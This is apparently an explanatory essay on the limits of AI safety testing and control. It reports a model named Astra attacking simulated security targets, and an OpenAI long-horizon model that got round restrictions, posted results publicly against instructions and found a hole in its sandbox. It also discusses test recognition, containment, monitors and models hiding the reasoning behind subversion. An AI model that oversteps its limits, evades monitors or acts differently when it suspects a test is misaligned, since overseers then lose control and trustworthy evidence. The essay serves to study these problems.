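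The same uncertainty affects UK AISI's result with the simulated security challenges. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified its inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. But the institute points out that in real incidents, models from other developers have wrongly called parts of an environment simulated and then acted outside their limits. A model willing to attack simulated targets is therefore safe only if it is also good at telling them from real ones.

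### Longer tasks than the tests covered

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a problem that existing tests missed. OpenAI had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods and gave some employees limited access to it. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. In one case, it posted results publicly despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

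Short tests can be misleading about longer tasks because of length alone. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs of 50 steps each without a failure. If the steps are independent, those 150,000 steps put the failure rate per step below about 0.002% with 95% confidence. A real task of 5,000 steps could still fail up to 9.5% of the time.

Even this calculation assumes that the risk is the same at step 4,000 as at step 40. That assumption was doubtful here because OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions. It also found that steps that each looked acceptable could together produce an outcome nobody would have approved.

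OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. The account gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell from it how often short tests give misleading results. OpenAI did make one kind of unfamiliar situation familiar, but only after the failures had happened.

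The Codex simulation used for Astra has a related limit. Each model wrote only the last turn of a conversation that other models had usually begun. The simulation therefore does not reproduce long sessions in which Astra would have to deal with the results of its own earlier choices.

### Safety cases for training

By September 2026, OpenAI wanted to apply this kind of argument before release as well. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unexpected complexity. This is also a generalisation problem, because evidence from the model at one stage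 of training has to support claims about the model at the next stage.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some proposed measures. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, improve containment, monitor agents live, and track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They would also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring. A threshold for test recognition is useful only if models continue to write down what they notice, because a model that recognised tests without mentioning it would pass.

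Containment requires the fewest assumptions about what a model has learned. If a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, has no connection to the internet, a model inside it cannot reach the internet whatever its inductive bias. This is a hard restriction, like a hypothesis class that excludes a rule. But it assumes that the sandbox is sealed, and the model in the long-horizon case found a hole in its sandbox after about an hour.

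According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls around it become more important. That order seems sensible, but it makes the argument depend most on how the model generalises when it reaches the widest range of users and tasks.

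Outside evaluators have started to examine some of the premises. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of models during training. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
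- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

The claim about incentives also depends on the assumption that models do not learn subversion unless training rewards it. The claims about tests and internal use describe what has happened so far, and extending them to wider use requires the assumptions in the table of methods. They also depend on the claim about detection. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, finding no subversion in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence, because evaluators might have missed the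 attempts. OpenAI has already measured a decline in this respect between Sol and Astra, and says further declines of this kind would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour.
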